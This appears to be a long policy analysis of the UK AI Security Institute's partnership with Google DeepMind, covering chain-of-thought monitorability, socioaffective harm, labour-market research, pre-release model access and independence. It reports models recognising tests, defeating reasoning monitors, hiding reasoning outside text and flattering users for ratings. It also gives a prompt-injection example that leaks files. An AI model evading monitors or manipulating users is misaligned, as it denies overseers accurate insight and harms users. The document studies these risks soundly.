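These are very good scores, and no chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The lower coverage scores mostly reflect missing calculations or derivations. A Google model graded other companies' models against Google's own. The results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, but this is only a partial check because Flash is also a Gemini model.

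The larger limitation is that a model has no reason to conceal its reasoning when it answers an examination question. Emmons and colleagues say that they measured how readable the reasoning is by default, and that developers still need separate tests in which a model has a reason to evade the monitor. The scores also cannot establish that the reasoning is *faithful*, or reflects the computation the model performed. A complete and readable proof would get full marks even if the model had reached its answer in another way. The researchers could not test faithfulness directly because nobody can yet fully interpret the computation inside a model. High scores are therefore necessary but not sufficient for good monitoring.

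### Is monitorability holding?

The evidence from 2026 is mostly discouraging. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Bearman works, published the review.

The clearest decline is at OpenAI, which reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, compared with its previous models. Astra could also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity. Media reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, one of the four developments in the 2025 paper reached a leading commercial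 model within about 14 months.

Google DeepMind was milder in its own report, saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models" but that the reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Both statements can be true, because a model can write clear text while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere. Google appears to have measured legibility much as its researchers had done in October 2025, so a good score doesn't show how much of the reasoning is missing from the text.

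The companies also tested whether models can control what they write in the chain of thought when told to. Google found Argon no better at this than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. OpenAI reported a substantial increase for Astra over its two predecessors, and Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt. A model would probably need this ability to deceive a monitor deliberately, but having it does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

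It would be a mistake to rank the companies by these results. They use different tests, and they ran most of them privately on their own models. Davies and Bearman propose five things that every developer should report:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the relevant facts about the model's design;
- how readable the reasoning is;
- how faithful it is;
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
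- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

No company reported all five, though each was reported by at least one company. Google reported how well monitors perform when given the reasoning, the actions or both, but it does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports.

Independent checks depend on access to the raw reasoning. Google has said it may grant this access where it is proportionate to a specific purpose. AISI seems well placed to ask, since Google has said the research MoU includes sharing its models. AISI could repeat Google's tests, run its own tests of faithfulness and apply the same methods to rival models. That would be a valuable result of the partnership, perhaps the most valuable, but there is no public sign that AISI has done it.

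AISI has also worked on the subject under its own name. In May 2026 it published Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which examines how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. *Loss of Oversight* draws on 25 interviews with experts, including some at leading AI companies. Joseph Bloom co-wrote both this work and the July 2025 paper. In July 2026 AISI described its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies run on their internal systems.

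That month's attack on Hugging Face showed why the question matters outside the laboratory, and that readable reasoning is no help if nobody is reading it. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught its agents' behaviour if it had been running, but this is the company's own judgement and was never tested.

### An assistant that does what it is told

The wellbeing research is about socioaffective misalignment, the harm a model can do while correctly following instructions. A monitor with full access to the model's reasoning could still miss this harm, because a model can cause it without having a harmful goal.

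Isaac and Larter wrote that this research would build on existing Google DeepMind work. They most likely meant *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, February 2025), which already had authors from both Google DeepMind and AISI. Iason Gabriel worked at Google DeepMind, while Hannah Rose Kirk and Chris Summerfield were affiliated with both AISI and the University of Oxford. The other two authors were Bertie Vidgen, of the company Contextual AI, and Scott Hale, of Oxford and the technology non-profit Meedan.

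The paper is theoretical. The usual approach to aligning an AI system is to treat a person's goals as fixed and check whether the system serves them. Kirk and colleagues object that a long relationship with an assistant changes both what the person wants and how they judge the assistant, so developers are trying to serve goals that their own product changes.

The authors expect this to matter more as assistants remember their users and do more for them. A personalised assistant is harder to replace, and its memory makes separate conversations feel like one relationship. Users can feel this way without believing that the assistant has feelings. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the simple chatbot ELIZA, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

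They call the main danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an assistant uses flattery, sympathy or other social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings, harming the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training a model to win approval can make it flatter people, but a company could also deliberately make users attached to an assistant to make money.

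The paper is mainly about influence that builds up through a relationship. Google's short definition is broader. It could cover an assistant that correctly follows a request for a dangerously strict diet, even if it uses no social cues to influence the user. The partners would need to decide whether they are studying single bad answers or gradual changes in a person, because a single bad answer is much easier to detect.

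Suppose Anna moves to a new city for work. She tells her AI assistant to remember her concerns, encourage her and take her side, and it does. When she is tired, she asks it to write polite refusals to her colleagues' invitations, and it writes them well. After a quarrel with her sister, she asks it to help explain why she was right, and it gives her good arguments. Six months later she talks to the assistant for two hours every evening and gives every conversation the highest rating, but she knows almost nobody in the city and has stopped calling her sister.

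The harm comes from the sequence of messages, even though the assistant has not lied or disobeyed and each message would pass an ordinary safety test. Anna's high ratings do not rule out this harm, because months of easy, agreeable conversation may have made other people seem like hard work by comparison.

A different assistant might have asked whether she really wanted to miss the dinner. Many people would find that question considerate the first time but intolerable if it came every week. Anna is an adult who asked for a note, not advice, and a company that overrides such requests for her own good is also taking some control of her life. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a real dilemma between present wishes and long-term benefit, and they don't give a rule for choosing between them. They suggest that an assistant could sometimes make help a little less immediate, so that people keep their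 own abilities, or offer reasons for changing a habit if the user wants them.

Anna might also have been worse off without the assistant. Some users of AI companions report feeling less lonely, and some research suggests that companions can help people at risk of suicide. Other research links social chatbots to addiction, depression and anxiety. Lonely people tend to form stronger attachments to AI, so finding that heavy users are lonelier does not show that AI made them lonelier.

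A convincing study would need to follow real users for months. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to the normal assistant or one that flatters less, then compare their friendships, mood and confidence in their own decisions. Google could run such a trial more easily than an outside laboratory because it controls the assistant. AISI could help choose the measures in advance, which would make it harder to report only the favourable results.

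Neither organisation appears to have announced a trial of this kind. The closest work on AISI's blog is AISI's own rather than joint research. In April 2026 the institute reported that how a user phrases a message affects how sycophantic the model's answer is. In June it introduced a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Both concern model behaviour that could matter in Anna's case, but neither measures how a model's answers affect the person reading them.

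### From tasks to jobs

The economic research also has to get from what a model does to what happens to people. Isaac and Larter outlined the method in two sentences, which amount to four steps:

1. Researchers simulate real-world tasks in different environments. For an insurance office, they might build a set of invented claims, with letters, photographs and policy documents.
2. Experts score and validate the tasks. An experienced claims handler could say whether the case is realistic and what a good decision would look like.
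3. Researchers sort the tasks by qualities such as complexity and representativeness. A disputed claim with missing documents is more complex than a change of address. A task is representative if people in the job actually spend much of their time on work like it.
4. They use the results to help predict longer-term effects on the labour market.

The announcement does not say who or what will perform the tasks. Presumably AI models will, perhaps alongside human workers for comparison.

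The method has a model attempt realistic tasks, which gives better evidence of what AI can do than estimates based on written job descriptions. *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that some findings from studies using such estimates match real patterns of AI use. In the United States, for example, both the estimates and usage data suggest that higher-paid work is more exposed to AI. But nobody yet knows how accurate the estimates are.

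A model that passes 80% of the simulated tasks could be able to do most of a job or only the quick and tidy parts. Sorting the tasks by representativeness in the third step helps to show which is true, provided that the researchers know how workers really spend their time.

The fourth step is the weak point. Suppose a claims handler works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them on routine letters. If AI writes all the letters without help, the same work takes 28 hours, so the insurer needs 30% fewer handlers. But if a handler must spend four hours a week checking the letters, the work takes 32 hours and the insurer needs only 20% fewer.

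Even this assumes that the amount of work stays the same. With 28 hours of human work for what used to take 40, the insurer could lower its prices and attract more customers. It would need as many handlers as before if its business grew by about 43%, and 16% fewer if it grew by 20%. The model's performance on the letters is the same in all of these cases, so a test of the model can't show the effect on employment. That effect depends on checking, prices and demand, and in practice also on how quickly firms adopt AI and what new tasks they give their staff.

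*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) combines an index of the tasks in British jobs with figures on vacancies. Almost all jobs had some exposure to AI by 2023/24, but only a minority were heavily affected. In the second quarter of 2025, job postings were 5.5% lower than they would have been if hiring had followed its pre-ChatGPT pattern. The researchers interpret this as early evidence that AI may already be displacing more work than its productivity gains create. That is possible, but the size of the effect depends on how well they estimated what hiring would have been without ChatGPT, in a period when much else in the economy was changing.

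The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published in January 2026, concluded that the available evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. The government had set up an AI and Future of Work Unit partly to produce better research.

AISI worked with that unit on a pilot study, which it announced in February 2026. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes an independent study of how much AI increases productivity in common workplace tasks, aimed at a representative sample of the British workforce. The announcement names the government unit, not Google DeepMind, as AISI's partner. A study of workers using AI can measure the time they spend checking and correcting its output, which a test of the model alone would miss.

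AISI and Google DeepMind could usefully combine the two approaches by publishing predictions for particular occupations, based on the simulated tasks. Researchers could later compare these predictions with actual hours, pay and vacancies. According to Kahn, William Isaac said the partnership would produce research on foundational questions rather than specific policy recommendations. Even so, ministers would probably want to know how well the method had predicted earlier changes in employment before using it for planning.

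## Gemini 4 Argon and the American request to test first

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October 2026 that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Google released the model worldwide the next day. AISI therefore had access to Argon before the public did, which was not the case with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Narayan did not say how much earlier AISI got access.

In the six weeks before his announcement, AISI's access to American models had become uncertain. Anthropic did not give AISI an important new model, and the White House asked two companies to withhold other models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

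### Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 in the United States

On 16 June 2026 a minister told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the Lords proceedings. But Washington had shown that it could interrupt such access. Earlier in the year it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded from recent US restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

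Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and made it available only to a set of American organisations, and AISI did not get access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

It is not clear whose decision this was. British officials told the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, which suggests Anthropic made the choice itself. But Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, including international ones. That suggests the government had at least some say.

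Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the Financial Times report at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His quoted answer did not explain why AISI had no access to the model.

### De Zoete's letter

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave a fuller account in a September letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne was already unhappy with AISI over the scheduling of a meeting. On 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI, waited almost two months for a reply and then been given a date when its members would be away. He asked for an answer by 15 September and did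 not mention Mythos 5.1.

De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies, and had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers. He also disclosed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

His first point shows that Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but this offers limited reassurance, because AISI's value to the government had depended on getting models that almost nobody else could get. It was one of a handful of organisations with early access in June, but by September, like every other foreign body, it had no access to Mythos 5.1.

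The test of Astra is better news for AISI. OpenAI began rolling out the model the same week Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so the test shows that American companies had not stopped working with AISI altogether.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on anonymous sources, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity policy office. Two days before the report, Burnham had met Donald Trump in New York, on a trip where he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety.

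Accounts of the reason differ slightly. According to Stan, officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, while Business Standard reported that they wanted to make sure the models themselves were secure.

How the request affects AISI depends on why American officials want to test first. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American networks too, so officials may want time to repair those networks before anyone abroad has the model. In that case AISI has to wait for the repairs, however good its own testing is. But if officials want to test the models for risks, they are doing much the same job as AISI, and the two governments could share the work.

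Either way, the White House asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a delay can leave too little time for repairs. In the earlier example, testing and repairs need five weeks and start six weeks before launch. If US officials have the model to themselves for the first three weeks, AISI can still run its first tests and report a serious weakness. But the company then has only one week for a repair that needs two, so it must postpone the launch or release the model with the weakness.

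A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had still tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release. US officials may have finished testing those models early enough for AISI to test them too, or the policy may have been newer or less strict than the official implied.

ITPro connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. If ITPro is right, AISI had already missed the chance to test those models before launch when Politico reported the request, so most of the harm had probably been done. Neither company confirmed agreeing to the request, though Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying.

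The British government played down the effect, saying AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies "including OpenAI and Anthropic". It did not deny that the White House had made the request or say which of the new models AISI had received.

### Google's restricted launch

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, six days after Politico's report. At first it gave the model only to members of its Fairwind Program, whom it described as trusted cyber defenders. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes the members as governments and trusted partners. Some British bodies may have been among them, but membership would not show that AISI was testing the model.

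Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google released Argon to these defenders and its own internal teams without its cybersecurity guardrails. They needed the model's full ability to find and repair flaws. Google was still working on the safeguards for everyone else and said it would keep gathering feedback from early testers "as we iterate on guardrails".

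This affects what AISI could usefully test in early October. Testing a version like the one the defenders had would have shown what Argon could do, but not how well the public version's safeguards worked. Those safeguards may have changed until shortly before the launch, so a weakness AISI found on 5 October might have been gone by 13 October, and a late change might have introduced a new one.

Google's engineers were also using Argon by then for everyday work, such as debugging and moving large bodies of code. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon* describes an early demonstration in which a team of Argon agents found ways to save memory across Google's data centres. Even a test that began on 30 September would have come too late to address the risks of use inside the company.

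### Whether Washington asked Google too

The reports of the White House request name only OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public evidence either way on whether Google received the same request.

Google said in its launch announcement that it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. This shows that American officials were to get Argon early, but not that they asked Google to keep the model from AISI in the meantime.

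Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* went further, reporting that Google would release the model only after finishing testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. But Google was quoted as saying it was taking part in the American process "while we gradually expand access", so the testing and the expansion could have happened at the same time.

The US official's remark about "every new frontier model" would cover Argon if he meant it literally. But he was explaining a request to two other companies, before Google had announced Argon. Given that timing, Politico's failure to mention Google is not good evidence that Google was exempt.

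AISI's later access to Argon also does not show whether Washington asked Google to wait. Washington may never have asked, it may have asked and finished its own tests before 12 October, or British ministers may have persuaded it to drop the condition.

### What Narayan's announcement establishes

The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes at length from the text of Narayan's speech at Imperial College London, which is on the government's website. It reports that he said ministers had spent "the last few weeks" working with the US government and the companies "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House, in Scotland, to the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

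Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models more widely, as The Indian Express noted, but the word "retain" suggests that access was at risk. They would hardly have spent weeks trying to keep it otherwise.

He then said that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Argon. The speech therefore does not show whether AISI had access to Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's two September models.

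On 13 October Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, announced that Gemini 4 Argon was available globally. Developers and businesses could pay to use it directly, and subscribers to Google's two higher paid plans could use it in the Gemini app and in search, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). People on the free version still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

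Testing was therefore under way 12 days after the restricted launch and one day before the wider one. Neither Narayan nor press accounts gave a starting date. The table shows how much the starting date matters, using three possible dates and the same five-week example.

| If AISI got Argon on | Relative to the restricted launch | Before the wider release | Work AISI and Google could finish before the wider release |
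|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 29 days before | 42 days | Tests, repairs and a second test |
| 30 September | Same day | 13 days | First tests and most of the write-up |
| 12 October | 12 days after | 1 day | Almost nothing |

Narayan's words fit all three dates, and Google could accurately describe any of them as early access.

There is also some reason to think that AISI had not finished testing. Narayan said on the Monday that its scientists were "now conducting" the evaluations, and Google released the model on the Tuesday. Unless the work ended overnight or the speech was slightly out of date, Google did not wait for AISI's full results. This would not necessarily have been reckless, since AISI may already have passed on its most urgent findings.

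In the same speech, Narayan told developers: "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was only advice.

### What Google published about outside tests

Google reported far more about Argon's safety than about earlier models. On the day of the wider release, it published a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It also produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, whereas the report on Gemini 3 Pro was 25 pages.

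The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through both documents. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, he summarises the model card's account of testing as the usual mix of internal evaluations, human and automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. His summary of the card does not mention AISI.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing, and further sections with the same title under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Each is about a page long. Google's assessment of how close Argon comes to the critical levels for loss of control has no section with that title, although loss of control has become a higher priority for AISI.

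The report also has a separate page on "Working with Other Third Parties". Google evidently distinguishes independent testers from other outsiders it works with, and a government institute could belong to either group. The section titles name no organisation, so they are not evidence that the report includes AISI's findings.

Outside tests were especially important for this model because Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber-attacks and for dangerous biological information. It also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a third threshold, for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might be able to evade human oversight unless extra protections were in place.

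Mowshowitz found that Argon was much more aware than earlier models of being tested, though he thought the evidence on how much this mattered was mixed. He also reported that the model could often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it had a reason to, but that doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Both findings make outside testing harder. If Argon behaves well because it recognises a test, AISI could get the same misleadingly good result as Google. A tester would need more than one day to disguise the tests and, if possible, read the model's reasoning.

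AISI appears to have published no result on Argon by December 2026.

### Priority access when another government comes first

The episode shows how another government can affect the "priority technical access" that Google, an American company, promised AISI in the government MoU. If Washington asked Google to delay AISI's access, Google could agree and arguably still keep its promise, because AISI could get access after the US government but before almost everyone else.

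DeepMind's base in London gives Britain less protection than one might expect. The Indian Express described Britain as a country that "is not home to any major AI developers". Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, but the description is fair if what matters is who owns the company. However, an American ban on sharing a model with any foreign national, like the one reported for Anthropic, would be hard to apply to a laboratory with its headquarters abroad and could be awkward for Google. Nothing suggests that Google faced such a ban over Argon.

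Washington also has more ways to pressure Google than London does. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and shut it out of military contracts, after a dispute that The Indian Express connects with the rollout of Mythos. The newspaper's view is that Google wanted to avoid a similar standoff. Google may therefore find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" American request. Britain could not easily use its own purchases this way, because the MoU keeps them separate from the partnership.

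Asked about access, Narayan said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that, after the talks, Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. The Tribune reported that Britain had "secured" access, but Narayan's answer was more cautious, since he was predicting what companies and the US government would do.

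He also promised to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The government's plans total £1.6 billion, with £500 million for direct investment in British AI companies and £1.1 billion for AI hardware, according to figures given to the Lords in June. This may eventually give Britain more AI of its own, but it would not give AISI access to Gemini. Even a legal right of access could force Google to choose between following British law and complying with an American request.

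AISI's main bargaining strength is probably its usefulness. It has far more money than its American counterpart and three years of experience testing the leading companies' models. US officials have a good reason to bring AISI in early if they want thorough tests finished quickly, but less reason if they want to secure American networks before anyone abroad gets the model.

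## Is the arrangement too close?

In December 2025 AISI became a research partner of Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Fortune magazine's Kahn asked the company about this at the time, because the partnership could raise concerns about whether AISI would "remain objective".

Other critics worry less about the joint research than about AISI's general position. AISI needs companies' consent to test their models, and it hires their former employees. It belongs to a government that uses Google's products and wants Google's investment, and it publishes little about individual models. Any of these could make AISI too gentle with Google, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

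### Testing a research partner

William Isaac of Google DeepMind replied that the research was unpaid, would be published and was "a separate kind of relationship". Kahn noted that Isaac did not directly address the question about objectivity.

The lack of payment removes one motive for leniency, but there are others. Suppose Priya, a researcher at AISI, has spent a year working with Google staff on a paper about monitoring Gemini's reasoning. She needs one more experiment on a model that only Google can provide. That month, AISI's testers find that the newest Gemini often hides its reasoning, and they ask Priya to review their draft. She may be honest and still prefer the milder of two wordings. The problem mostly goes away if she has no part in the tests, but it is unclear from Isaac's answer whether the same people do both the joint research and the testing.

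The promise to publish covers only the joint papers. The doubt is about AISI's tests of Gemini, which mostly stay private, and checking the joint papers wouldn't show whether those tests were fair.

The best defence of the partnership is that the research should make AISI better at testing. Someone who has studied how a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor will be harder to fool when testing the next Gemini. The partnership also gives AISI a little power over Google. Isaac called AISI "the crown jewel of all of the safety institutes" and said that working with it sent "a really strong signal" about responsible conduct. AISI could end the partnership, which would remove that signal and embarrass Google. The two sides also seem to have published no joint paper in the first ten months, so AISI's researchers have had little shared work to protect.

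### The power to refuse access

At a hearing on 8 July 2026, Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI's lack of statutory authority left Britain relying "on the good graces of the Americans" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly wrote that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

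Neither Maynard nor Cavanaugh and Camilleri accused AISI of going easy on a company to keep its access. But even a tester who cares only about public safety might have reason to do so. Suppose AISI finds a serious weakness in a model and tells the company privately. The company fixes it, and AISI must decide whether to publish. Publication is worth 1 unit to the public, and testing the company's next four models is worth 3 units each, or 12 in total. On these numbers, AISI should not publish if it thinks there is more than a one-in-twelve chance that it will lose access to those models as a result.

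The numbers are invented, but they suggest where to look for the effects of dependence. A tester risks little by telling a company about a fault in private, since the company usually wants to know, but risks more by telling the public. So a dependent tester might search as hard as an independent one and report everything to the company, but publish only in general terms, without naming anyone.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* fits this description. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, AISI found that people could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varied across companies. It did not publicly name the companies that did worse. However, a tester with no fear of losing access might also withhold the names, to avoid directing attackers to the weakest model.

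The government's conduct is somewhat better evidence that dependence makes it cautious. When the press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not given AISI its newest model, the Cabinet Office did not complain. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes a spokesperson as saying that AISI continued "to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointing out that it had just tested a model from OpenAI. This response was probably sensible, since the government could not compel Anthropic and wanted its cooperation later, but a regulator would hardly have responded to a company's refusal in this way.

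There is also evidence that companies tolerate unwelcome findings. Maynard told the July hearing that AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period. OpenAI cannot have welcomed those admissions, but it still let AISI test its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before release. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but it withheld the model from every other organisation outside the United States too, so this does not look like a punishment.

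There is less evidence about Google. In May 2026, The Indian Express carried the report of safety gaps in Gemini. Google evidently did not cut off AISI's access in response, since AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon five months later. But a single mention of Gemini alongside its rivals gave Google little reason to do so.

### Former colleagues

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The Star's reprint of the same New York Times feature, reports that AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies and universities as well as from AI companies. Its caption describing AISI as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google" is therefore an exaggeration, but some of the people who moved from Google were senior. Geoffrey Irving, for example, led a safety research team at Google DeepMind before he became AISI's research director.

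A former Google employee might still own Google shares, or find it unpleasant to criticise friends. The hope of a future job is probably a more serious problem. AISI pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so a tester in her twenties may well expect to work for one of them later. Even an honest tester might wonder how a harsh report on Gemini would look to future interviewers.

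Civil servants already have to declare relevant interests, and senior ones need permission for some jobs after they leave. A dispute over Matt Clifford in September 2026 raised doubts about how strictly the government handles conflicts of interest. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. He took a global lobbying role with Anthropic, and the government reportedly agreed at first that he could remain chair. Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned the company.

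Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government considered any conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from certain decisions. Matt Clifford had resigned as chair of ARIA by 7 September, three days after her letter. That day Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked ministers for the assessment behind the original decision. He also asked, in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), whether they would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

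The government apparently considered it enough for Clifford to step aside from some decisions, but two committee chairs did not. Although the case involved neither AISI nor Google, the same disagreement could arise at AISI if, for example, a head of testing accepted a job at Google DeepMind and offered to avoid work on Gemini for her last three months.

However, few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model or built its safeguards, so an institute that refused to hire from those companies would be more independent but would probably miss more problems. People also move to AISI because they prefer public work. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. None of these critics cites a case in which someone's past or future employer affected a test of Gemini.

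### Google as supplier and investor

The government tests Gemini and also uses it for more than planning documents. In a pilot in Northern Ireland, Gemini saved teachers an average of 10 hours a week, according to government figures that Kahn reports. Google had also promised to invest £5 billion in the UK in 2025, to support AI infrastructure and research and help modernise government IT systems.

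eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* linked such investment to softer regulation when the government renamed AISI in February 2025. It argued that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was moving towards a friendlier position on business, because strict rules can slow product launches and push investors away. The argument applies to AISI too. A public warning about Gemini in the week of an investment announcement would be awkward for the ministers who control AISI's budget.

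The procurement terms in the government MoU protect rival suppliers who fear that Google's close relationship with the government will win it business, but they do not protect AISI from a department that has already chosen Gemini and would rather not hear about a fault. The conflict-of-interest clause also concerns future procurement, not testing.

Suppose that three days before a department gives a Gemini tool to 50,000 staff, AISI finds that a hidden instruction in a document can make the tool leak files. The official in charge of the launch would have an obvious reason to call the weakness theoretical. The Cabinet Office has been responsible for both AISI and the adoption of AI in public services since July 2026, so one minister could have to settle the argument. Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI has a similar double task, which 10 Downing Street describes as unlocking the opportunities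 of AI while managing it safely.

But a customer also has a strong interest in an honest test. If Gemini leaks files, the department using it suffers the damage and its minister has to explain the leak to Parliament. In that respect, a government that uses Gemini has more reason to look for faults than one that does not. The incentive is strongest for faults that would hurt the government itself, such as leaks, and weaker for dangers to the public in general, such as help with a biological weapon. Investment provides no such incentive.

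Google's access to political leaders is harder to assess. Before his statement on AI at the end of November 2026, Burnham phoned Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to ask how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. A prime minister would naturally ask, but the heads of companies whose models AISI tests can advise him directly on whether the law should bind them.

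### Parliament and the unpublished results

Most of these worries would matter less if outsiders could check AISI's work. At the July hearing Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said Britain had the deepest public-sector understanding of the models and their risks, "with democratic accountability". The committee he was addressing asked that month to meet AISI, but in September it was still waiting for a workable date. Byrne wrote that the meeting was central to the evidence his committee needed to finish its inquiry.

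The delay may be innocent, since AISI changed departments that summer and a request could easily have gone unanswered. It affected questions about every company, so it is not evidence that AISI favoured Google. But it does show that MPs could not count on prompt access to AISI, even while investigating its field. The committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, did not seem to hold the delay against AISI, and called AISI's work "invaluable" in its November report.

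Ministers have a reasonable case for withholding technical results, which could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But they have also refused to say which models AISI has access to, so MPs have little information when they ask whether it treats companies equally. When Maynard questioned the quality of the tests in July, Narayan replied that AISI's evaluations were "present in the safety cards", the documents that companies publish with their models. That answered Maynard's point about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not have answered the same point about Gemini 3.1 Pro or the Flash models, whose cards mention no outside testing.

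Narayan also offered to give the committee further detail on the evaluations. A private briefing would be a good compromise, because MPs could compare AISI's treatment of Google with its treatment of other companies without giving attackers any useful information. They would need to see the dates and the versions tested as well as the conclusions.

### Critics of AISI's scope

The Ada Lovelace Institute has criticised AISI and the government's policy several times, mostly over what AISI covers and the government's powers rather than AISI's closeness to Google DeepMind. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director, objected that AISI had explicitly cut bias from its scope. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that ignoring the data used to train models risked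 leaving critical decisions to "the most powerful internet platforms".

A narrow scope can benefit companies even if no one softens a finding. If AISI never tests whether a model treats job applicants of different races equally, it will never embarrass a company on that subject. But the new scope does not look like a favour to Google, because AISI kept its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, where serious findings could do more to delay a release than findings on bias.

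### The case for working closely

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the arrangement at the July hearing. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had gained access to unreleased models through a law. Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that it had gained this access by building an institute good enough that companies wanted to work with it.

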